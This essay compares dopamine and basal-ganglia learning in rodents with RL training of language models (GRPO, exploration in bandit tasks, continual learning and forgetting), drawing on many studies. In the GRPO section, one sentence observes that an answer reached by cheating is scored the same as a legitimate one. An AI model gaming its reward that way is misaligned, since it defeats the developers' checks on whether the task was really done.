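Other experiments suggest that the errors need not concern reward. Chang, Gardner and colleagues changed the flavour of an expected reward without making it better or worse. Rats normally learn from such a change, but they did not when the researchers blocked the brief rise in dopamine. In three experiments, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* tested artificial bursts of dopamine while rats learned which events followed which. The rats associated the cues before the bursts with the events that came next, whether or not these were rewarding, but the cues did not gain value of their own. On this evidence, Steinberg's rats probably learned that the light meant sugar water.

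Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded natural dopamine release in rats during a sensory preconditioning task. In this task, animals first learn that one neutral cue predicts another and only later learn that the second cue predicts reward. Dopamine release in both the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum tracked errors in predicting both the neutral cues and the reward. These results suggest that dopamine also helps train something like the predictive component in Sutton's design for an artificial agent.

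Dudhabhate and Costa count findings of this kind among the strongest challenges to the standard theory, though Costa led one of the experiments himself. They expect neuroscientists either to improve the theory greatly or to abandon it. They are most interested in a version in which dopamine still carries a prediction error, but the error contains more information than a single value.

### Looking back from the reward

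*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) challenged the standard theory more directly. Temporal-difference learning estimates how much reward will follow a cue. In the paper's alternative, the animal looks back from a reward and works out whether a cue came before it more often than chance would predict.

Suppose that 10 tones each lead to a reward, and another 10 rewards arrive without a tone. The probability that a reward follows a tone is 1, and the probability that a tone came before a reward is 0.5. The animal can calculate the first probability from the second by multiplying 0.5 by the ratio of rewards to tones, 20/10. Remembering what came before a few important events may also be easier than predicting what will follow every cue.

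The two theories make similar predictions in most standard tasks, so the team designed 11 tests in which their predictions differ and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In the first test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops, which the mice had no reason to expect. But the dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need to learn that sugar was good.

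In a later test, mice received two cues in sequence before a reward, and the researchers suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the reward. Every mouse still learned the task and developed a positive dopamine response to the first cue. On the standard account, the suppression should have prevented them from learning about that cue.

Jeong and colleagues conceded that they had tested temporal-difference models only with the usual assumptions about states, meaning how the animal divides its experience into situations. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) responded to them on this point. In its experiments, mice licked less and released less dopamine in response to a cue when extra rewards arrived without warning, but neither response changed when another cue announced the extra rewards. Looking back from rewards to the cues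 that preceded them does not easily explain the difference, because the share of rewards that follow the original cue falls in both cases. A temporal-difference model can explain it if the wait between trials counts as a state with its own value. Unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable, so the cue brings a smaller improvement.

The reply counts against Jeong's particular model, but it works only if modellers choose the right state for the waiting period. Jeong's team had complained that modellers can choose states so freely that no experiment can refute the theory. Modellers used the same freedom to address an earlier puzzle, the finding that dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Dudhabhate and Costa note that a temporal-difference model reproduces this climb if value rises more and more steeply near the goal.

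The laboratory behind Jeong's experiments has since tested how the time between rewards affects the learning rate. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues trained two groups of mice for about an hour a day to expect sugar water after a tone. One group had 50 trials a day with 60 seconds between them, and the other had six with 600 seconds between them. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the second only 8.8, so both needed roughly an hour and a half of training in total. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the second group. The same relationship between trial spacing and the number of trials needed held when mice learned to fear a tone that came before a shock.

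In the worked example above, each pairing counts equally at a learning rate of 0.2, however long the animal has waited. Burke's results show that this is wrong for mice, at least in simple tasks. The backward-looking model gives a reason for the learning rate to grow with the time between rewards. A modeller could add the same rule to a standard temporal-difference model, but that model gives no reason for it. Neither kind of model has yet explained both this result and the one with announced rewards.

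### Repeating an action because it is familiar

Most of this argument concerns the nucleus accumbens, but dopamine seems to have a different function in the tail, a region at the back of the striatum. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. The signal did not respond to the sounds or depend on the size of the reward.

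An action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse goes left after low tones half the time, going left produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left nine times in ten, the error is 0.1. The dopamine signal in the tail shrank in this way as the mice learned, even after the researchers accounted for changes in how the mice moved. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Stimulating dopamine there as a mouse chose didn't alter that choice, but over the session the mouse became more likely to repeat it after the same sound.

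An action prediction error can only strengthen what the animal already does. In the team's simulation, a learner with only these errors kept choosing at random. An actor and critic trained on reward prediction errors learned the task, and they learned it faster when a second system, trained on action prediction errors, was added. When the actor's connections were allowed to decay once the reward was predictable, the second system took control of the choice. The mice showed a similar change. Silencing the tail had little effect early in training but a consistent one once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

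Habits may form this way: an animal learns an action through reward, and repetition then maintains it even if the reward later loses its appeal. The finding is compatible with the prediction-error account of the nucleus accumbens, but it shows that dopamine does not carry the same kind of signal throughout the striatum. Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats such as puffs of air, and Greenstreet's team do not yet know how this response relates to its role in learning from repetition.

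### Learning without losing the past

None of these mechanisms needs a separate training period. The animal acts, and the outcome changes its synapses within seconds. Learning can also happen in larger steps. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (Bernklau, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) found that when a task's rules changed, mice discarded what they had learned and reset their expectations.

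Reward learning alone would still be slow, and it would give the brain no good way to remember a single event that later turned out to matter. In 1995 McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that mammals solve this problem with two complementary systems. The hippocampus, a structure on the inner side of the temporal lobe, quickly stores particular events and keeps them distinct, while the cortex slowly learns what many events have in common.

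An experiment with an artificial neural network showed why the cortex should learn slowly. The network had already learned facts about animals and plants. Training it intensively on penguins, which are birds but swim and cannot fly, made it lose some of what it had learned about other animals. Mixing penguins in with the earlier examples let it learn the exception without that loss.

Replay could provide this mixture in the brain. Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular places, so running along a track activates them in order. Wilson and McNaughton reported in 1994 that cells that had fired together during a run tended to fire together again in the sleep that followed. Later work found that whole sequences were replayed in a fraction of a second, some of them backwards from the place where the rat had stopped to eat. Ambrose and colleagues found in 2016 that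 larger rewards led to more backward replay, so reward seems to influence what the brain rehearses. Replay also appears to matter for memory, because rats became worse at learning where to find food when Girardeau and colleagues disrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay during rest. Machine-learning researchers use replay for a similar purpose.

Kenji Doya proposed in 1999 that the basal ganglia learn from reward, the cerebellum learns from errors that show what the correct movement would have been, and the cortex learns the structure of its inputs without needing either. Many researchers now describe this cortical learning as prediction, because each moment's input can correct the forecast made just before it. Language models learn in a similar way during pretraining, but an animal keeps learning throughout life, and its own actions help determine what input comes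 next. Doya's division is a useful simplification, but evidence that dopamine also tracks errors in predicting neutral cues blurs the boundary between reward learning and prediction.

### Where the reward comes from

All of this learning depends on reward, but artificially triggered dopamine can substitute for a natural reward in the striatum. Mice learn to press a lever that switches on their own dopamine neurons, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* mentions that some kept pressing even when each press also shocked their feet. A healthy animal's learning therefore serves its needs only because other circuits normally link dopamine to food, safety and company.

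Some of these circuits are present from birth, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Betley and colleagues showed in 2015 that mice learn to avoid flavours and places they have experienced while certain hypothalamic hunger neurons were active. Food quiets these neurons, so eating brings relief as well as a pleasant taste. Han and colleagues found in the same year that activating a group of brainstem pain neurons could replace an electric shock in teaching mice to fear a sound. Reward also depends on the animal's current needs. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when an animal has had its fill of one food, its dopamine response to that food falls at once, without the animal having to learn over several meals that the food is less rewarding.

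Social reward is harder to explain. Dölen and colleagues found in 2013 that mice come to prefer a place where they have had company, and that this preference depends on the hormone oxytocin acting in the nucleus accumbens. No comparable account exists for guilt, admiration or the wish for approval. One reason these are hard to explain, according to Steven Byrnes, is that innate circuits can recognise sugar by its chemistry, but a feeling such as guilt depends on thoughts about another person, which each brain has to learn to represent in its own way.

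Curiosity may add a source of reinforcement that doesn't depend on bodily needs. *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* describes a simulated animal that learned the effects of its actions, using surprising events in place of reward. Researchers don't know how the brain weighs hunger against pain or company, or whether it combines them into one number. Some now propose that different dopamine neurons carry prediction errors for different kinds of reward, and that each kind has its own value function.

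## Does reinforcement-learning training already supply action selection?

A language model produces each token by selecting among competing candidates. The network scores every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose a model working on a mathematics problem has just written down a total. The next word could be "So" with probability 0.6, "Wait" with 0.3 or "But" with 0.1. "So" tends to lead to a conclusion and "Wait" to a check. The software draws one of these words at random, and developers can make the draw more or less random with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares the three probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most likely word.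 The chosen word becomes part of the context and affects the probabilities of every later word, so drawing "Wait" can change the whole answer.

Most tokens a language model writes have no effect outside the conversation. When a model works as an agent, a separate program searches its output for text in an agreed format and carries out the action written there. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this with Google's Gemma 2 models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. At each step of a game, the model could write up to 256 tokens, including some reasoning and then "ACTION=" followed by the name of a button. The program extracted the name by pattern matching and pressed the button. If it found no valid name, it pressed a random button, and during training the model received a penalty of 5. Tool calls in coding and research products work in much the same way, with a search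 query or a command instead of a button.

### A policy learned from observation

Pretraining gives the network a usable policy before it receives any reward. Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, that animals have nothing like this. When the next letter in the training text is "a", pretraining makes the network more likely to output "a" in the same context, which turns an observation directly into behaviour. A person's brain also predicts what it is about to see and hear, but there is no straightforward way to convert a prediction of someone else's voice into a command to one's own mouth.

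Byrnes thinks people imitate each other because past reward has, directly or indirectly, made them want to. In his example, Ahmed queues for a few minutes and gets ice cream. An onlooker learns what the queue is for, but this gives them a reason to join only if they already want ice cream or want to copy Ahmed. Similarly, seeing someone skateboard may make people more likely to take it up if they admire the skateboarder, and less likely if they despise them. Pretraining has no such filter, so the network learns to continue the text it is trained on, whoever wrote it.

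Like pretraining, the action prediction errors in the mouse striatum strengthen behaviour regardless of reward. But they strengthen only what the mouse already does, so they need to work with a reward-trained system. Pretraining can produce useful behaviour without such a system because it starts from an enormous record of what people did.

A comment below Byrnes's 2026 essay *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* shows how imitation can turn into action. A base model, which has had only pretraining, might continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. This plan is only text until someone connects the model to tools, when it can start to achieve something. Many of a language model's preferences among actions may therefore not have been learned from reward. Byrnes limits the argument to pretraining, since post-training changes behaviour in other ways.

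### Training the choices with reward

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is now one of the usual ways to train models on mathematics by RL. It repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, drawing each token from its current probabilities.
2. A reward function scores each answer. For mathematics this can be a program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
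3. The training program calculates an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely in their contexts, and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula for the advantage is:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

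Suppose that four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The correct answers have an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the wrong ones have (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, each score equals the mean and every advantage is 0. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time.

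For one token, the basic policy-gradient rule changes the scores that go into softmax as follows, where p is each token's own probability:

change for the chosen token = step size × advantage × (1 − p)

change for every other token = −(step size × advantage × p)

Suppose the model drew "Wait" in the example above, the answer turned out to be correct, and the step size is 0.5. The score of "Wait" rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.35, while the score of "So" falls by 0.30 and that of "But" by 0.05. After softmax, the probability of "Wait" rises from 0.30 to 0.44. If the answer had been wrong, it would have fallen to 0.19. Real steps are far smaller. They also change weights that the network uses in many other contexts, so one update can affect how the model continues very different text.

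Developers usually add safeguards, and Schmied and colleagues used two common ones. The first, clipping, removes any benefit from changing a probability by more than a set proportion in one round of training. With a limit of 20%, training would stop pushing up the probability of "Wait" in that round once it had risen from 0.30 to 0.36. The second keeps the new policy close to the starting one by penalising the model for moving far from a frozen copy of itself.

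The advantage resembles a reward prediction error, with the group mean as the expected reward. But the training program can compute the mean only once all the answers are finished. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts reward raises its estimate of reward when the tone sounds, whereas GRPO has no estimate for a half-finished answer. If a model takes a wrong turn after 1,000 tokens, corrects it after 3,000 and reaches the right answer after 5,000, the tokens of the detour get the same advantage as all the others. Over many answers the detour should still become less likely, because answers that contain it are correct less often, but learning this takes many samples. A correct answer that the model reached by cheating gets the same score as one it reached legitimately.

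Some RL for language models trains a critic. For tic-tac-toe, Schmied's team added an output to the network to estimate the value of the current position. They used the estimate to calculate the advantage during training, but a released model generally produces text from its policy alone. In the actor–critic agents that Byrnes has in mind, the learned value function also evaluates plans before the agent carries them out.

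The other large difference is when learning happens. UT Austin's lecture slides *How models are made* explain that after release, a prompt changes only the network's activations (its temporary internal signals). If a user finds that the model's advice worked, the model does not become more likely to repeat the choices that produced it in the next conversation.

### What reward training changes

If RL gives a model a bias like the one the basal ganglia add, it should change the model's choices among continuations that the base model could already produce. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this by comparing Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, with a copy they trained with GRPO. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, training raised the share of correct answers from 10.0% to 19.3%.

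The team then ran the two models together to write each answer. Where both models ranked the same next token highest, the software sampled from the base model. Where they differed, at about 4% of positions, it used the RL-trained model's top token. The combination got 18.4% of answers right, achieving about 90% of the gain from training, although the base model supplied about 96% of the tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what set the borrowed tokens apart. The RL-trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its score to 13.2%. With the same opening, using the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7%, so committing firmly to a choice was not enough. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule reduced the score to 4.5%, even though the RL-trained model used the word more than five times per answer.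 They suggest that training may improve the timing of such checks, and that simply making more of them does not help.

However, in a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of these borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording rather than clear decisions. Each one also changed the context that the base model continued from, and the answers became nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Nobody has shown which of these changes mattered.

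Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate knowing a reasoning move from knowing when to use it. They compared nine base models with "thinking" versions, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They sorted the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 types based on its activations, and for each type they trained a vector to push the base model towards that kind of step. The base model then wrote the answer, and the thinking model's activations determined only when to add a vector and which one.

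For the four thinking models trained purely by RL, this closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores while steering only 5 to 12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, it closed only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, while imitating another model adds new ones. However, they trained the vectors to reproduce the thinking model's next tokens, so some of that model's skill may have come through the vectors as well as the timing.

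In both experiments, a network trained by reward biases another network's output at certain points. This looks like the relationship between the cortex and the basal ganglia, but the researchers built in the separation. In an ordinary RL-trained model, the same weights generate the candidate tokens and determine how likely each one is.

A longer answer can also include choices between whole lines of thought. *Logic-RL* (2025) describes a model that, after RL on logic puzzles, proposed several solutions, tested them and went back to check that they were consistent. It presents this behaviour as emerging from training. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* disputes that kind of claim, because base models have usually read text containing such reasoning before RL. When researchers applied RL to a base model that had not learned these reasoning patterns, the patterns did not appear.

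Liu and colleagues claimed in 2025 that longer RL training let a model solve problems that the base model failed no matter how often it tried. Byrnes doubts that this shows a new ability. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). That is an enormous practical improvement, even though the base model could already take every step. This dispute matters less than it seems for action selection, because a selection system is meant to choose the right available step more reliably.

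Byrnes still thinks that most of what a model can do comes from imitation. He roughly estimates that RL might provide only 0.01% of the information the model takes in, even if it used half of the training compute. A commenter objected that a little information can matter a great deal if it shapes the model's goals and general methods of reasoning, and Byrnes agrees that RL is important in practice. His estimate is best read as a measure of how much RL has to work with, since selection would achieve little if there were few good options to choose from.

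In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that reward comes too late in this sequence. They tested models on algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and found that the models' reasoning was too closely fitted to their training data. They propose using reward in pretraining itself.

### Gates and prediction errors inside the network

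A network could also develop parts that work like the brain's without anyone designing them. Michael Frank and O'Reilly proposed that the basal ganglia act as a gate, controlling what enters working memory. Frank has helped look for a similar gate in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Transformers use attention to bring in information from earlier in the text. Each position has a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content. The current position produces a query, and the better the query matches an earlier key, the more of that position's value the network uses.

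Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, trained small two-layer transformers on a written working-memory test. Each item consisted of an instruction to store or ignore, a symbol, and the name of one of two memory registers. The network had to indicate whether the symbol matched the one currently stored in that register. Like mental arithmetic, the task requires updating one register while leaving the other unchanged.

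In a network that solved the test perfectly, the instruction to store or ignore a symbol changed that symbol's key. In the second layer, keys for stored symbols received 86.8% of the attention and keys for ignored symbols received 0.4%. When the team replaced a stored symbol's key with the key it would have had under an "ignore" instruction, attention moved away from that symbol every time. The keys therefore worked as a gate on what went into memory, and the queries as a gate on what came out.

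Not every network learned this. Of 20 further networks, five reached perfect accuracy, and three of those five quickly passed both tests for gating. Many of the others failed those tests but still answered correctly at least 94% of the time, so they must have used some less reliable method.

These networks learned by predicting the correct answer and received no reward. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to do what a gate does without RL or a separate structure like the basal ganglia, which supports the view that existing training may be enough. It is much weaker evidence about full-sized language models. A transformer also doesn't need to empty a register, because the old symbols stay in its context and it can stop attending to them.

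A second experiment, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024), tested Meta's Llama 3 70B for signals like those of dopamine neurons. The model played 30 rounds of a simple text game. In each round it went left or right to reach one of two places, then chose left or right again and received a reward. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could improve only by using the results in its context. It often found the best route, while a version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance.

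The team compared the model's choices with those of simple learning programs. A program that valued later rewards through temporal-difference learning matched the model better than one that considered only the next reward. A program that repeated its most frequent past choices did worse than guessing. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference program's errors. Switching it off made the model play worse and less like that program. Switching off a feature that hardly followed the errors did not worsen the match.

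Demircan and colleagues found similar features, with correlations of 0.75 or more, when the model predicted another agent's moves across a grid. They also found such features when the model learned which items tended to follow others in a sequence without rewards. Dopamine in rats likewise tracks errors in predicting neutral cues.

This is good evidence that a language model can contain something like a critic, even though nobody added one. But a dopamine signal changes the connections that will make the next choice, whereas these features disappear with the activations. Next time, the model has to work out the values again from the text in its context. Whether this kind of learning can last for weeks depends on how context and notes are used.

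### Weak exploration

Demircan's team chose the moves at random for the first seven rounds to make exploration easier. Schmied's experiments did not include that help. They used a bandit task, in which each of several buttons gives a random reward around its own average. The player has to divide its presses between the best button so far and others that might be better.

With 10 buttons and 50 presses, the smallest Gemma 2 model tried an average of 40% of the buttons, and the two larger models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models did most of their exploring in the first 10 presses, then kept to the best of the few buttons they had tried.

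The team also asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to use a standard method called the upper confidence bound (UCB). One common version gives each button the score:

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of presses so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed that button, and ln is the natural logarithm. After 22 presses, a button with an average of 0.5 from 20 presses scores 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06. A button with an average of 0.3 from only two presses scores 0.3 + 1.76 = 2.06, so the player presses it again. The player presses any untried buttons first.

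The model's written calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it pressed the best button it had already tried, although it should have pressed an untried one first. Researchers call this the knowing–doing gap. Good written reasoning doesn't guarantee a good choice of action, because the final token still comes from the model's learned probabilities.

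Pretraining may have shaped those probabilities badly for this task. When one button appeared repeatedly in the history, the smallest model chose it again up to 96% of the time, even if its reward was low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it still preferred buttons it had already tried.

After 30,000 RL updates, the smallest model tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. Adding a simple curiosity reward, 1 point for trying each untried button, increased the share it tried from 50% to 70%. In tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, RL training raised its average result from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. When a fixed rule made the largest model try every button first, it did almost as well as the UCB method. It could therefore use information well, and its main weakness was in gathering it.

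These were small and medium-sized models from 2024 playing short games, so the percentages do not describe the much larger models of 2026. Schmied's team expected the findings to carry over to larger models but did not test this. Other evidence suggests that training on mathematics can reduce variety. Across 16 answers to a problem, Zhang's base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, while its RL-trained version produced only 3.2. With 256 attempts per problem, both models solved about 61% of the problems, so the RL-trained model no longer had an advantage. What a model learns about exploring seems to depend on whether its training rewards exploration.

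### Brain and model compared

Existing RL does give language models a reward-trained bias on their choices, both between actions and between steps of thought. The larger differences are in the critic and in when learning happens:

| Component | Brain | Language model trained by RL |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The cortex activates several possible actions at once | The network scores every possible next token, mostly using what it learned in pretraining |
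| Selector | The basal ganglia add a reward-trained bias to a competition that also involves the cortex and brainstem | The same network's weights contain the bias, sampling picks a token, and an agent program carries out any tool call |
| Critic | On the standard account, the ventral striatum keeps updating an estimate of future reward | A group average or a trained critic supplies the expected reward during training; a released model usually has no separate critic, though similar signals can appear in its activations |
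| Reward source | Innate circuits respond to things such as food, pain and company, depending on the animal's needs | Developers choose the source, such as an answer-checking program, human judgements or another model |
| Time of learning | Connections can change within seconds of an outcome, throughout life | Weights change in batches before release; afterwards, usually only the context and activations change |

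## Why do a model's weights stop changing at release?

A language model's weights stop changing at release because developers switch off the training algorithm, which could otherwise keep running on the model's conversations with users. They do this for four main reasons. New training can damage old abilities, and a network that trains for long enough may get worse at learning. Most conversations also come without a reliable score to learn from, and a model that keeps changing is expensive to run and test.

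### Forgetting with a single weight

Suppose a network has only one weight, w. On task A its error is (w − 2)², which is lowest at w = 2. On task B its error is (w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. A developer trains the network on A until w reaches 2, then trains it on B alone. B's error doesn't depend on how well the network does on A, so w moves to −1, and the error on A rises from 0 to (−1 − 2)² = 9. If the developer instead trains on an equal mix of both tasks, w settles at 0.5 and the error on each is 2.25.

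*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes early experiments in which even a little training on new data made simple neural networks forget drastically, far more than people do. Early neural-network researchers had expected forgetting to be mild. In 1986, a few years before those experiments, Hinton and colleagues suggested that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks.

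Mixed training works better than the example suggests, because the example's single weight cannot suit both tasks. A real network can usually learn both from mixed training, as in the penguin experiment, so forgetting results from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity.

The most widely used remedy, replay of old examples, provides this mixture. Regularization instead adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the example, the network would then minimise:

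(w + 1)² + λ(w − 2)²

With λ = 1, w again settles at 0.5. With λ = 3, it settles at 1.25, where the error is 0.56 on A and 5.06 on B. A stronger penalty protects the old task and makes the new one harder to learn, a trade-off researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. In a large network, it is also hard to tell which weights mattered to the old task, and van de Ven and colleagues think large problems may need replay.

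### Why large models forget less

A gradient lists how the error would change if each weight increased slightly. When the network takes a small training step on task B, the error on A changes by roughly:

−(step size) × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. With one weight, the gradients can only agree or conflict, but with millions they can also be at right angles, so that the sum is zero and the step on B barely affects A. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) found that gradients in wider networks were closer to right angles and that these networks forgot less. In theory, an extremely wide network would hardly need to move its weights. However, *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that weights still moved a lot in networks wider than those in practical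 use.

Replay also works in small language models. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 specialised kinds of text. Without replay, the models became worse at predicting their original training text, and the smallest models worsened most. Drawing 1% of the new training data from the original text was enough to prevent this. According to the formula they fitted for computer code, that 1% reduces forgetting as much as making the model about 16 times larger.

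Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field spent years on the wrong problems because it studied small networks on long series of tasks. A modern language model goes through several stages of training on very different data, and this would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. He adds that forgetting is often shallower than it looks, because interference tends to be strongest in a network's last layers, so researchers can often recover performance on an old task by retraining only those layers.

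Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) support him in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, which makes nearly 30 comparisons of models before and after a stage of training. They counted every question that a model answered correctly before and incorrectly afterwards, because remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another. After correcting for lucky guesses, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, and generally less in larger models. Knowledge about culture declined most. Some losses were only apparent, because the model's answer was hard to extract. For example, a coding model asked about a president might answer and then carry on writing code.

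These results show that forgetting need not be catastrophic when developers choose the data and train in large stages. They are weaker evidence about a model that makes thousands of small updates from whatever its users type.

### Staying close to the original model

How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers from another source. In RL, it learns from answers it has just produced itself, which researchers call on-policy data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six benchmarks of other abilities. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare the methods at the same level of skill on the new task. The old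 abilities hardly changed with RL but declined with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Shenfeld's team attribute this to how much each method changes the model. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, X and Y. The model gives X 60% of the time, Y 10% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time. If RL rewards X and Y equally, it can remove the wrong answers and keep the old ratio, which gives about 86% for X and 14% for Y. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use Y pushes Y towards 100%. Both methods remove the wrong answers, but fine-tuning changes the model much more.

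The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change. One version averages ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. This average is ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 after RL and ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 after supervised fine-tuning. Another version, which averages over the old model's answers, predicted forgetting best. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition test and 71% in the language models.

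Reward itself does not seem to explain why RL causes less forgetting. In the image test, the team worked out which correct labels required the least change from the original network, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. On the chemistry questions, training a language model only on its own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, worked about as well as full RL.

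*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for RL in Llama and Qwen models and also traced it to on-policy data. Harmon and colleagues, however, saw similar forgetting after RL and supervised fine-tuning. They compared finished models whose developers had used different data, so their result is better evidence about real products than about the methods themselves. Shenfeld's team do not know whether their finding holds for the largest models. RL also has a drawback for learning on the job, since a model that has never seen a new client's name is unlikely to produce it by chance and needs some other way to learn it.

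### Losing the ability to learn

A network that remembers everything could still become worse at learning new things, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) tested for this by training a network on a long series of image tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell a new pair of object types apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures, and the team tested it on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder over time, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well. It scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some settings it did worse.

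In a second experiment, a network learned 100 kinds of object, five at a time. The team kept training it on the old kinds, so forgetting could not explain a decline. Up to 40 kinds, it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but by 100 kinds it was 5% less accurate. The decline was worse for a simulated ant that learned to walk by RL. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time, even though its surroundings had not changed.

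Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning that they were almost never active. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, adds these steps to ordinary training:

1. For each unit, keep a running average of its output's size multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Leave recently reset units alone until they have had time to become useful.
3. Every so often, reset the unit with the lowest average by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero.

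For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.3 and −0.1 scores 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.2. A unit with the same weights but an output of 0.01 scores 0.004, so the algorithm would reset it first. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not disturb what the network already does. In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm reset about one unit every 200 updates. Resetting units eliminated the decline in the 100-object experiment, and the ant kept improving when the team combined resets with a slight penalty on large weights. The penalty alone also preserved plasticity in the two-object tasks.

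Dohare's team did not test language models because doing so would have cost too much. Lampinen expects less trouble in language models because developers already use normalization, which keeps signals inside the network in a steady range, and weight decay, which shrinks large weights. Dohare's team, however, found that normalization made the problem worse. Lampinen also mentions researchers who attribute the problem to abrupt switches between artificial tasks.

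*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested transformers that had both normalization and weight decay, with 5 million to 314 million parameters excluding vocabulary embeddings. The models trained on eight languages in a repeating cycle, 5 billion tokens of one language at a time. After each cycle, the team trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. At most sizes, learning other languages at first helped the models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually became slower to learn it. The three smallest also slowed down when trained on a constant mix of all eight languages, so abrupt switches between languages cannot be the whole cause.

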